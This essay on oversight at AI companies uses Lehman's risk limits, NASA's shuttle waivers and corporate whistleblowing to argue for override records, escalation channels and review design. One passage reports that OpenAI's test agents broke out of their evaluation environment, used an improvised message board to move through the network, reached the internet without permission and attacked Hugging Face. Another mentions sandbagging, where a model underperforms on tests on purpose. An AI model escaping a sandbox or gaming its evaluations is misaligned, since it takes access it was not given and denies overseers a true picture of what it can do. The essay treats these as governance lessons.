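Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, had a strong risk function by most outward signs. The court appointed the lawyer Anton Valukas to examine why the bank failed, and his *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) describes a risk group of about 450 professionals that the industry widely regarded as among the best.

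Lehman's central control was its risk appetite limit, the amount it was prepared to lose in a year through market movements, defaults by trading partners and sudden events. Staff compared the firm's risk with the limit every day. Lehman told regulators, rating agencies and its own board that the limit was a meaningful constraint.

In 2006, Lehman Brothers' leaders decided to invest much more of the firm's own money in commercial property and in loans to heavily indebted companies. They raised the risk limit for the 2007 financial year from $2.3bn to $3.3bn, although the chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, had argued for $2.6bn or $2.7bn. They also changed how they calculated the limit, which would have been several hundred million dollars lower under the old method. Two more increases brought it to $4bn by December 2007.

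Lehman also limited the size of any single loan deal, and had told outsiders that it would waive the limit only in rare circumstances. In late 2006 it stopped enforcing the limit because it was losing business to larger rivals. Antoncic wanted to keep the limit. So did Alex Kirk, who ran the lending business and might have been expected to oppose it. Richard Fuld, the chief executive, and two other executives overruled them.

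In May 2007, Lehman committed to buying the apartment company Archstone. It left $2.3bn of its exposure to the deal out of its risk calculation until August. If it had included this sum promptly, staff would have seen at once that the firm was over its risk limit. Management did not tell the board until 15 October that the firm had been over the limit for more than four months.

Lehman had also excluded its property and private equity investments from its stress tests, which estimate losses in a severe shock. When staff included them in an experimental test in 2008, these investments accounted for $10.9bn of an estimated $13.4bn loss.

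Staff at Lehman Brothers did record breaches. An internal email refers to entries, with risk managers' comments, in the firm's risk system for 13 August 2007, when both the property business and its division were over their limits. But the risk managers could not order anyone to sell the investments, and the executives with that power had chosen the strategy.

The directors were unlikely to help, since all of them later told the examiner they had agreed with the strategy. Valukas also notes that the risk function had no global head of market risk throughout 2007 and 2008.

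The examiner concluded that managers had regularly disregarded or overruled the firm's risk controls. But he found no breach-of-duty claim worth bringing against them for doing so, because the limits were internal rules that management was free to exceed.

A simple count of breaches would be a misleading measure of Lehman's risk-taking. Lehman raised the limit, changed the calculation, omitted a large deal and stopped enforcing a rule, which reduced the number of breaches anyone would record even as it took more risk. An AI developer could do the same by raising a capability threshold, choosing an easier test or deciding that a product falls outside the framework.

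### Six waivers before Challenger

An override can become routine even when managers follow the official procedure. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the space shuttle's solid-fuel boosters against hot gas. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that the main O-ring in one joint had failed to seal and that the backup ring was damaged too. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, imposed a launch constraint. This barred the shuttle from flying until engineers solved the problem or showed that it would not recur on the next flight.

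Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, waived the constraint for six flights in a row. On 28 January 1986, the O-rings in a different joint failed and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, reported in 1986 that senior managers who took part in the launch decision had not known about the constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers. NASA had no system that required all levels of management to consider waivers. There was no waiver on record for Challenger's last flight. Five days before that flight, an entry in the tracking system had marked the O-ring problem as closed, although the design of the joint had not changed.

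Mulloy was responsible for delivering the boosters and could also waive the constraint on them. Because the shuttle had returned safely after the last waiver, even a careful manager could have granted the next one. Six safe flights are poor evidence of safety, just as a run of approvals can be poor evidence about a review board. A flaw with a 1 in 20 chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight would still allow six safe flights about 74% of the time, compared with 99% for a flaw with a 1 in 1,000 chance.

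AI developers face the same temptation when they release a model despite an unresolved concern and nothing goes wrong. They have even less reason to feel reassured than NASA had, because successive models can differ far more than successive shuttle flights did.

### Taking waivers away from the programme

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003, after a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported later that year that NASA had more than 3,000 waivers in force for critical shuttle components, more than a third of which it had not reviewed in ten years.

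The board recommended a separate technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body that could grant waivers from them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule, so a programme manager who wanted to fly with a known defect would need a waiver from people who gained nothing from launching on time.

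The Columbia board proposed a much stronger form of independence than researchers have measured in banks. Lehman's risk officer could argue against a higher limit, but the executives who wanted to take the risk also set the limit. Under the board's proposal, the programme could not grant itself a waiver or avoid needing one by changing the standard or reclassifying the problem. If the independent authority did nothing, the rule would stay in force.

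NASA adopted part of the proposal. By the time the shuttle flew again in July 2005, NASA had made its chief engineer the technical authority, who could delegate decisions to senior engineers. By 2007, it had replaced this arrangement with separate authorities for engineering, safety and health, whose funding and reporting lines were independent of the programmes. Programme managers still formally accepted the remaining risk, but they needed the authorities' agreement to do so. Disputes could go up to NASA's administrator, who made the final decision.

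In one such dispute, in June 2006, Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, advised against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, decided to launch, arguing publicly that the foam endangered the shuttle more than its crew, who could take refuge in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. He also argued that waiting would put pressure on the schedule for later flights. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but did not fight the decision, because they agreed that the crew would have a refuge. Discovery returned safely, though one safe flight is very weak evidence that Griffin was right.

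Griffin's decision was an override like Mulloy's waivers, but much easier to scrutinise. He knew about the objections, made the decision himself and gave reasons that others could check. If the Space Station had later become unavailable as a refuge, his staff could have told him that his main argument no longer held.

An AI company could similarly let only an officer outside the product teams grant exceptions to its safety framework. NASA's funding would be harder to copy, because its headquarters received its money from Congress, whereas an AI company's headquarters needs revenue from the products that the officer might delay. The officer would therefore still be subject to the company's need for sales.

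### Doctors who had to justify a prescription

Griffin chose to explain himself. A randomised trial suggests that requiring people to explain themselves can change what they decide. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker and colleagues, 2016) covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, and looked at visits for respiratory infections that antibiotics do not help, such as colds and flu.

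All the clinicians received training on the prescribing guidelines. The researchers then randomly assigned the practices to receive none, some or all of three further measures for 18 months. In one of these, a clinician who tried to prescribe an antibiotic saw a prompt for a written reason, which went into the patient's record, where other staff could read it. If the clinician left the box empty, a note that there was no justification appeared in the record instead. Clinicians could still prescribe, and they did not have to write anything if they cancelled the prescription.

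| Measure | Inappropriate prescribing at the start | After 18 months | Fall beyond the control group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Comparison with the best-performing colleagues | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |
| Suggested alternatives on screen | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points, not statistically significant |

Prescribing in the control group also fell, by 11 points, perhaps because of the training or because clinicians knew that researchers were watching. Requiring a written justification therefore accounts for only about 7 points of the 18-point fall. A company that required written reasons for overrides and compared their number before and after could easily overstate the benefit by a factor of two or more.

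The effect also faded when the requirement ended. Linder and colleagues reported in 2017 that over the following year, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% at the practices that had required a justification. The control group finished the year at 11.8%. The clinicians had apparently responded to the box on the screen without forming a lasting habit, so a company would have to keep the requirement in place.

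### Stock explanations from British companies

British companies' experience with written reasons is less encouraging. Under the "comply or explain" rule of the UK's corporate governance code, a listed company can depart from a recommendation, such as having different people as chair and chief executive, if it tells shareholders why. This flexibility is useful because a rule that suits most companies may not suit all of them.

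*Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) covers 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance with the UK corporate governance code increased over the period, but companies that departed from it often gave shareholders standard, uninformative explanations. For example, a statement that the board considers its arrangements appropriate would fit almost any company and any departure.

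The differences between the two kinds of explanation probably matter. The clinicians wrote about one patient at the moment of decision, and colleagues with the same training could judge what they wrote. The companies described a standing arrangement once a year and could repeat the text the following year. Their readers were scattered shareholders, who had little reason to challenge the governance of a profitable company. A clinician could also easily cancel a prescription, whereas a company might have had to replace its chair.

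For an AI company, a contested flagship launch is closer to replacing the chair than to cancelling a prescription, because the chief executive has a great deal to gain from going ahead and has staff who can write a persuasive justification. The trial is better evidence about small, frequent exceptions, such as an engineer turning off a monitor for one job or a team postponing a test. Requiring a one-sentence written justification could make people reconsider these exceptions with little extra effort. Small exceptions matter because Lehman's excesses and NASA's waivers both built up through separate decisions.

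### What an override record should contain

The record should name one person who made the decision. When OpenAI explained its release of the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, it wrote that "we" had decided, which left no specific person to question. The named person should also have had the authority to decide differently, or the company will find a junior employee to sign.

The reasons have to answer the reviewers' objection. If reviewers warn that a model might help with cyberattacks, a paragraph about its value to customers does not address the warning. An explanation that would also fit a different launch is probably a stock explanation of the kind Arcot and colleagues found.

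Permission to override the risk function should end on a fixed date unless someone renews it with fresh reasons. Without a date, an exception can stay in force after everyone has forgotten why it was granted, as happened with many of the space shuttle's waivers. The record also has to specify what happens if nobody renews the permission. The company can restrict access to a model that customers use through its servers. An expiry date is almost useless once the weights have been released, so an override that allows their release needs closer scrutiny beforehand.

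Someone who can reverse the decision must read the record, preferably before the launch. Lehman's log of breaches and the comments in it did not meet this requirement. In an AI company, the reader could be a board committee that can halt a release, as long as its members do not share the chief executive's reasons for wanting the launch.

Finally, the company should track how often reviewers object and how often managers override them. Four overrides in a year would be alarming if reviewers had objected five times, but less so if they had objected forty times. A fall in overrides can also be a bad sign if reviewers have given up objecting. The company should also count every change to a limit, a test or the scope of the framework as an override, since Lehman made all three kinds of change to avoid recording a breach.

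An entry recording an override could be short. In an invented example, the entry names the chief executive as the person who decided to release a coding model on 3 March, although reviewers wanted another month to test its hacking ability. The reason given is that only 200 vetted customers will have access and the company will monitor all their use. Permission ends on 3 June, or earlier if a customer gets past the monitoring. The board's safety committee received the entry on 1 March, and it is the third override that year, out of seven objections.

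### How OpenAI's duty compares

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains some of these parts. It requires the company to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions in which that reasoning might fail.

| Part of the record | What OpenAI commits to |
|---|---|
| Named decider | No name in the justification, though the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision |
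| Reasons | A justification for every covered model, but no duty to answer an objection |
| Expiry | Foreseeable conditions under which the justification may fail, but no end date |
| Reader with power | None specified for the justification |
| Count over time | A public log of material changes to the framework, but no count of overrides |

Listing conditions has an advantage over setting a date, because a condition can fail the week after a launch. But somebody has to notice the failure, and the framework does not assign anyone that job. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to reassess the risk and update its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Those grounds could include a serious incident or further training that changes the model's capabilities.

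OpenAI also checks every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. This resembles an expiry date, but nothing expires if the company leaves a report unchanged. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. These exceptions save work, but a model can become more dangerous without changing, for example if criminals learn to use it better. To catch that, the company would have to rely on its separate promise to act when its reasoning no longer holds.

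Lehman most conspicuously lacked a public log of changes. OpenAI must publish and justify material changes to the framework within 30 days. If it raised a risk threshold shortly before launching a model that would have crossed the old one, outsiders could notice the timing. But they could not see a decision that a model remained below an unchanged threshold, even if the reviewers disagreed.

Companies that sign the EU's code send their model reports to the European AI Office, which gives someone outside the company a chance to question the reasoning. However, the code does not ensure that the directors who could halt a release will see that reasoning first.

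A company's lawyers may resist a fuller record. If a model later caused harm, a record showing that the chief executive had rejected a specific warning would help anyone suing the company. Managers might respond by writing as vaguely as possible or by settling disputes in conversation. Requiring a record of every objection would reduce this problem, since a missing entry would itself be a breach. Reviewers might also object more often, to protect themselves if something went wrong. Counting objections that later proved unfounded would help with this, though for rare and severe risks the company may wait years to find out which ones those were.

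## Do staff warnings reach someone who can stop the work?

An objection does little good unless it reaches someone who can act on it. On the evening before Challenger's last flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against launching because cold weather would stiffen the O-rings. Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice after a private discussion. The Rogers Commission found that the NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the engineers' opposition.

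### What a warning has to get through

Someone has to notice the problem, which is hard if each team sees only part of the evidence, and then be willing to speak up. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that put their vested shares at risk if they criticised the company, and it dropped the threat only after the news site Vox reported it.

A staff warning has to reach someone with the power to stop the work. An employee's own manager may lack that power, or may be responsible for meeting the launch date. Whoever has the power must respond while the work can still be stopped. Protecting the employee from punishment comes too late to help the first warning, but it affects whether anyone gives another.

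A warning works only if someone notices the problem, speaks up, reaches the right person and gets a timely answer. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 41% of problems get a timely answer from someone with power (0.8^4). A better hotline that raises one of these rates to 95% would bring the total to 49%. If the company punishes an employee for a warning and the share of colleagues willing to speak falls from 80% to 40%, the total drops to 20%. These figures are invented, but they show how punishing one employee could undo more than a good hotline achieves.

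### What the written channels promise

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee report possible violations, or concerns about how the company applies the framework, under a separate Raising Concerns Policy. The company promises to investigate these reports and correct the violations it confirms. It also runs an anonymous hotline. The framework does not specify who must hear a report or how soon they must answer.

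The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lets staff anonymously report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing it. Complaints about the officer's own conduct can go to one or more directors. Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation for reporting, to investigate reports, and to document its response to confirmed breaches. The officer regularly updates the board on substantial cases and overall trends.

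The policy sensibly lets complaints about the officer bypass the officer, but it doesn't spell out a similar bypass for complaints about anyone else. A complaint about the chief executive would go first to the officer, who works for the chief executive.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these promises into legal duties. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate.

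Large developers must also run an internal process for anonymous reports and update the person who made a report every month on the investigation and their response. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except those that accuse them personally.

| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Anthropic's policy of October 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Possible violations, and concerns about how OpenAI applies the framework | Possible breaches of the policy | Catastrophic danger to the public, and violations of the law |
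| Who receives the report | Left to a separate policy | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or directors if it concerns that officer | The developer's anonymous process |
| Time limit for an answer | None | None | Monthly updates |
| When directors hear | Not specified | Regular updates on substantial cases | At least every quarter |

The law is strongest on retaliation. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons. This demanding standard gives managers a good reason to document misconduct before they act on it.

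SB 53 is weaker on stopping the work, because nothing in the process suspends it while the company investigates. A developer could send its monthly update after the launch, and a quarterly report to directors could arrive two model versions later.

SB 53's whistleblower protection is also narrow. An engineer outside the safety teams who discovers a danger has to rely mainly on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Even a safety employee could report something serious that SB 53 doesn't cover. OpenAI did not designate the Preparedness Framework as its framework under California law, so a report that leadership had ignored the Safety Advisory Group might describe a breach of company policy but not of the statute. The testers who had doubts about GPT-4o would have had an even weaker claim to protection, since they could not point to a broken rule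 or a catastrophic risk.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

On 29 September 2026, the *New York Times* reported, citing messages it had seen, that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face (Business Standard, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The two employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

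The *Times* did not name the executives who received the emails. A Chinese summary of the full report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), cites employees who said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions and that Altman was not deeply involved. This does not establish that Brockman or Stuckey saw the emails or wrote the reply.

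OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was committed to security, had internal channels for reporting concerns and took every concern seriously. He said OpenAI recognised that it had to move faster, had slowed some of its development and was strengthening security in research and testing. In 凤凰网's summary of the statement, Pusateri does not dispute that the emails existed or explain why the executives answered as they did.

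In this case, the employees noticed a problem and their warning reached people with power, who responded without addressing their objection. The executives may have had good reasons to think the monitoring was adequate, but they reportedly cited the release date, a reason that could be used to reject any warning about any model.

The decision may look worse in hindsight than it did at the time. Reporters look for the emails that preceded a disaster, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar warnings were followed by no harm. But the two employees told the *Times* that colleagues had also been raising concerns about the testing for months, and that the company ignored those concerns or acted too slowly.

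OpenAI's own investigation found further missed chances, lower down in the company. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports, from the company's technical account, that a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but the on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent using the same message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

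Monitoring produced an alert on 27 June, so more monitoring might not have been enough. The on-call staff apparently had the power to stop the evaluation but judged that they didn't need to. They might have judged differently if they had known what the other team saw in May, though Sabin does not report whether they knew. A line to the board would have been little use to them that day, but a rule to stop the test at a second sighting of the same behaviour would have been more useful, provided someone was keeping a list of sightings.

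The 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted after the incident covers only alarms from monitoring software. An employee's email, however alarming, starts no such clock.

Personal contacts also mattered for people outside OpenAI. In September 2026, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy risks, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private ChatGPT conversations. According to 凤凰网, their report sat in OpenAI's official programme until the analyst Patrick Wardle contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded promptly. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid $500. A formal channel that depends on personal contacts serves new employees poorly, because they have fewer friends in the company and more to lose than Wardle had.

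### Three dismissals and two accounts

Around the time that report appeared, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October.

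The three say that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out on safety or working with outside researchers. Korbak says the company told him, but not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property, and the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before passing it on.

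Wang's account is different. She says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it did not.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. WNYC's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that an unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees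 for raising concerns".

On 8 October, the three published a four-page letter. They denied leaking concerns to *The Information*, a technology news site, about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, and wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI to ensure its models can still be monitored, to let outside assessors work inside the company as it had promised, and to protect open discussion between its own researchers and external ones. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations, so the public dispute is almost entirely about why the three lost their jobs.

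The two accounts are more compatible than either side's language suggests. Korbak could have been doing his job when he talked to METR and still have told METR something that a policy forbade. A company could also enforce a real rule mainly against people who annoy it. To tell these possibilities apart, an outsider would need to know what the policy says, what each of the three disclosed or opened, and whether other employees had done the same and kept their jobs. OpenAI had published none of this when Forlini wrote on 9 October. It may have sound reasons, including the privacy of those involved and the risk of a lawsuit, but the researchers say it has not given them the details either. METR, which knows what Korbak told it, declined to comment to NPR.

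SB 53 might not help the three even if their account is entirely right. The law protects disclosures to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, and METR is neither. If OpenAI dismissed a researcher for talking too freely to METR, the researcher would first have to show that an internal report about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law contributed to the dismissal. The demanding burden of proof would fall on OpenAI only after that.

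Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the letter went to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. These recipients were well chosen, because the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and both it and the Safety Advisory Group depend on employees to tell them what management leaves out. The replies that became public came from OpenAI's press account, its spokespeople and the research leader. A statement from the Safety and Security Committee that it had looked at the evidence would have carried more weight, because its chair does not work for the chief executive.

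At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

In a similar earlier dispute, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, and he says it was partly because he warned that China could steal the company's secrets. OpenAI denies this and says it had other reasons, according to heise online's *Attackers were able to read internal chats at OpenAI*. Aschenbrenner has also said that the personnel department gave him a formal warning after he sent a security memo to members of the board. If that is right, he was punished for raising his concerns through the most direct channel available.

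Two disputed cases do not prove that OpenAI retaliates, but suspicion alone can deter employees from speaking up, and they cannot check the company's version. OpenAI could reduce that suspicion without publishing personnel files. A director with no role in the launch could examine the evidence before the company dismissed any member of the safety staff who had raised an objection in the past year, and OpenAI could tell colleagues that the review had taken place. The drawback is that an employee who expected to be sacked could file an objection to gain time.

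### Why more reports can be a good sign

The number of internal complaints a company receives depends on both how many problems it has and how many of them staff report, so a high number doesn't necessarily mean the company is badly run. Suppose one developer has 100 safety problems in a year and its employees report 10% of them, while another has 50 and its employees report 60%. The second developer receives more reports than the first (30 compared with 10), even though it has half as many problems and fewer unreported ones (20 compared with 90).

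The best-known evidence comes from ordinary companies. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses a large hotline provider's records of more than a million reports from roughly a thousand listed American companies. Companies whose staff used the system more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in fines and settlements. This suggests that more reports don't simply mean more misconduct, since more misconduct should have led to more legal trouble.

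The study does not prove that the hotlines prevented lawsuits. A well-managed company may encourage its staff to speak and also face fewer lawsuits because it treats its customers and employees decently. Most hotline reports also concern matters such as harassment, pay and theft, where an investigator can usually establish what happened. But deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough takes judgement, and the investigator may know less than the person who complained.

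The number of staff reports at an AI developer is most informative after an event that should change it. If reports from the safety teams fell by half in the months after a disputed dismissal, while the models and workload stayed much the same, the most likely explanation would be that staff were afraid to report. Directors who receive quarterly reports under SB 53 could easily make this comparison. They would also need to count concerns that staff raise with their managers or by email, or they could wrongly conclude that staff had stopped raising concerns.

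### A direct line to the board

The emails about monitoring went to executives who wanted the models out on time. A director has less reason to care about a particular launch date, and the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, who does not sit on the company's board, has even less reason. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.

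Warnings that reach the board may still not lead to action. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the company's internal security with top leaders and the board, beginning before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Among other things, they complained that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many unrelated projects. OpenAI says that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores, invests heavily in security and responds decisively to the risks it finds. One of AsiaOne's sources said that in August 2026 the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure.

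These warnings were about espionage and theft, not model testing, and the board may have acted on some of them in private. But if the sources are right, staff could raise concerns with the directors for years, but the directors had no obligation to answer, and staff did not get a result that satisfied them.

Directors can also receive more warnings than they can read. In an invented example, employees file 400 safety concerns a year, four of which should stop a launch, and each concern takes a director two hours to examine. If four directors share the work, each spends 200 hours a year on it, or 25 full working days, which is a lot for a part-time job. If an internal office sends them only the 40 concerns that look most serious, each director spends 20 hours, but the office may hold back one of the four that should stop a launch.

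Letting employees appeal to a director would recover some of the concerns that the office wrongly holds back. If a tenth of the employees whose concerns were held back appealed, the directors would receive 36 more cases and spend 18 more hours each. The person who filed the serious one would probably be among them. The office should not report to anyone responsible for the launch, or it will tend to hold back the awkward cases.

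The larger harm may be to ordinary management. A team leader can often fix a missing test in an afternoon, while a committee of directors would need a briefing to understand what the test was for. If employees routinely bypass their managers, managers hear about problems later and have less reason to look for them. Similarly, in Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates put in less effort when a superior steps in more often. Some managers will also become defensive, and an employee who has embarrassed one may find the next promotion harder to get, a form of retaliation that is hard to detect under any statute.

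A company could limit these drawbacks by sending most concerns to the manager first. If the manager has not answered the substance of a concern within, say, three working days, the concern would go to the risk function, and from there to the directors. An employee could skip the manager if the manager was responsible for the launch. Three days is too long when an AI agent is already moving through a network, so somebody on duty also needs the authority to pause the work at once and explain later. That person will sometimes stop a harmless test, and the company has to accept this without blaming them, because on-call staff who expect blame for a false alarm will tend to let the test run.

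## How can a review be quick without becoming a formality?

It is safer for a company to let people stop work quickly than to let them approve it quickly. If somebody on duty stops a harmless test, the company loses a few hours, whereas it may be unable to undo a dangerous launch that a committee has approved. But product teams have a reason to avoid a committee that examines everything at length. Reviewers can speed up approvals in several ways, and a team in a hurry can abuse each of them.

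### Sorting cases by risk

A company saves the most time by giving most proposals only a brief check. Suppose it handles 1,000 proposals a year, and a full review takes 20 hours while a brief check takes half an hour. Fully reviewing every proposal would take 20,000 hours. If the company sorts the proposals by risk, fully reviews only 100 of them and briefly checks the rest, the total falls to 2,450 hours.

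A risky proposal could be mistakenly sorted into the group that gets only a brief check. Suppose ten of the 900 proposals in that group are dangerous. The company could pick 5% of the 900 at random and review those fully. This would take about 900 extra hours and have a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten. Random checks would miss most of the dangerous proposals, but over a few years they would show how well the sorting works, which the company might otherwise learn only from an accident.

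Microsoft decides whether a system needs a "sensitive uses" review based on what the system is for. Its Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook, requires the review if a system could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, injure someone physically or psychologically, or threaten human rights. A product team could avoid a rule based on the size of an update by splitting the update in two, but it can't avoid this rule that way because people will still use the product for the same things. The rule works less well for a general-purpose chatbot. Somebody will use it for medical or legal advice, so reviewers must either treat every update as sensitive or use another criterion to decide which updates need review.

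The number of cases teams submit to such a review is weak evidence of how well it works. An outsider would also need to know how many cases the reviewers changed or refused, and how many systems should have gone to them but didn't. Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India bypassed a different review board, which had clear thresholds for when a review was due.

### Meta's instant decisions

For years, Meta employees checked new features of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for threats to privacy, harm to minors and the spread of misleading content. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) describes internal documents that set out a plan to automate up to 90% of these assessments. An AI system would approve most changes, including important updates to the company's algorithms.

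Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire and receives an "instant decision" listing the risks the AI identified and the requirements the team must meet before launch. TipRanks' *Meta plans to automate many of product risk assessments, NPR reports* adds that the documents covered sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. This is compatible with the 90% figure, since most changes to a large app are minor, and even a sensitive area has minor changes. But then the important decision is whether a change is low-risk, and the system makes that decision from answers the product team wrote.

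An instant decision also makes it easy for a team to reword its questionnaire answers after an unwelcome result and try again. After a few attempts, it will know which words to avoid. With human reviewers, each attempt might take a week, and somebody would probably remember the last one. Meta could limit this by keeping every version of a team's answers and sending a proposal to a person if the answers changed after an unfavourable decision.

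Automation may still be an improvement for simple cases. The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection* quotes Meta as saying that language models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas". An interviewee in TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* thought a company that wanted both speed and quality would have to use more AI, with people checking it. The former executive in the headline thought Meta's plan would increase the risks. Human review could also fail. Less than three months after the plan became public, Reuters revealed that several of Meta's departments had approved the rules on romantic chats with children.

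Meta has less freedom here than most companies, because it agreed with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2012 to review the privacy of product updates. It has said that products in the European Union would keep a separate review process. Meta could use that process to test the automated system, since some features launch in both places. If European reviewers kept finding problems in features that the system had passed, Meta would know that the system was missing them.

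### Routine approvals and small changes

A committee can also let one member approve routine cases without a meeting, as research ethics boards do on their expedited track. This saves the other members time, but product teams will soon learn which member is the most lenient. The chair should therefore assign the cases, and the company should compare how often each member sends one to the full committee.

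Small changes can also add up. A team might give a chatbot a longer memory in March, access to email in May and permission to spend money in July. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one could reasonably approve all three without a full review, although the combined change would have needed one.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy determined when a new comprehensive assessment was due by comparing each new model with the last one to receive such an assessment. It was due if the new model had used at least four times as much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The same rule would work for products if the committee listed which new permissions count and how many of them trigger a full review.

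### Scores fixed in advance

People who want to launch will find reasons to discount a bad test result, and arguing with them takes time. Reviewers can avoid much of that argument by choosing the threshold before they see the score. OpenAI does this for its automated tests. If a model stays below the thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can conclude that the model needs no closer study.

Such a test can save a lot of work even if it raises many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 200 models are dangerous, and the test flags 19 of them along with 54 of the 180 safe ones. Reviewers then have to study 73 models closely instead of 200, and they miss one dangerous model. A first test should therefore be better at catching dangerous models than at clearing safe ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise says that some of its tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold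 but cannot establish that it has.

The easiest way to abuse a fixed score is to test the model badly. A team could give it too little time, leave out useful tools or test a version that refuses dangerous questions. OpenAI's rules address this by requiring tests on a version that rarely refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available tools. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. The model may also underperform on purpose, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. OpenAI was still only researching this problem when it published the framework.

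### From months to days

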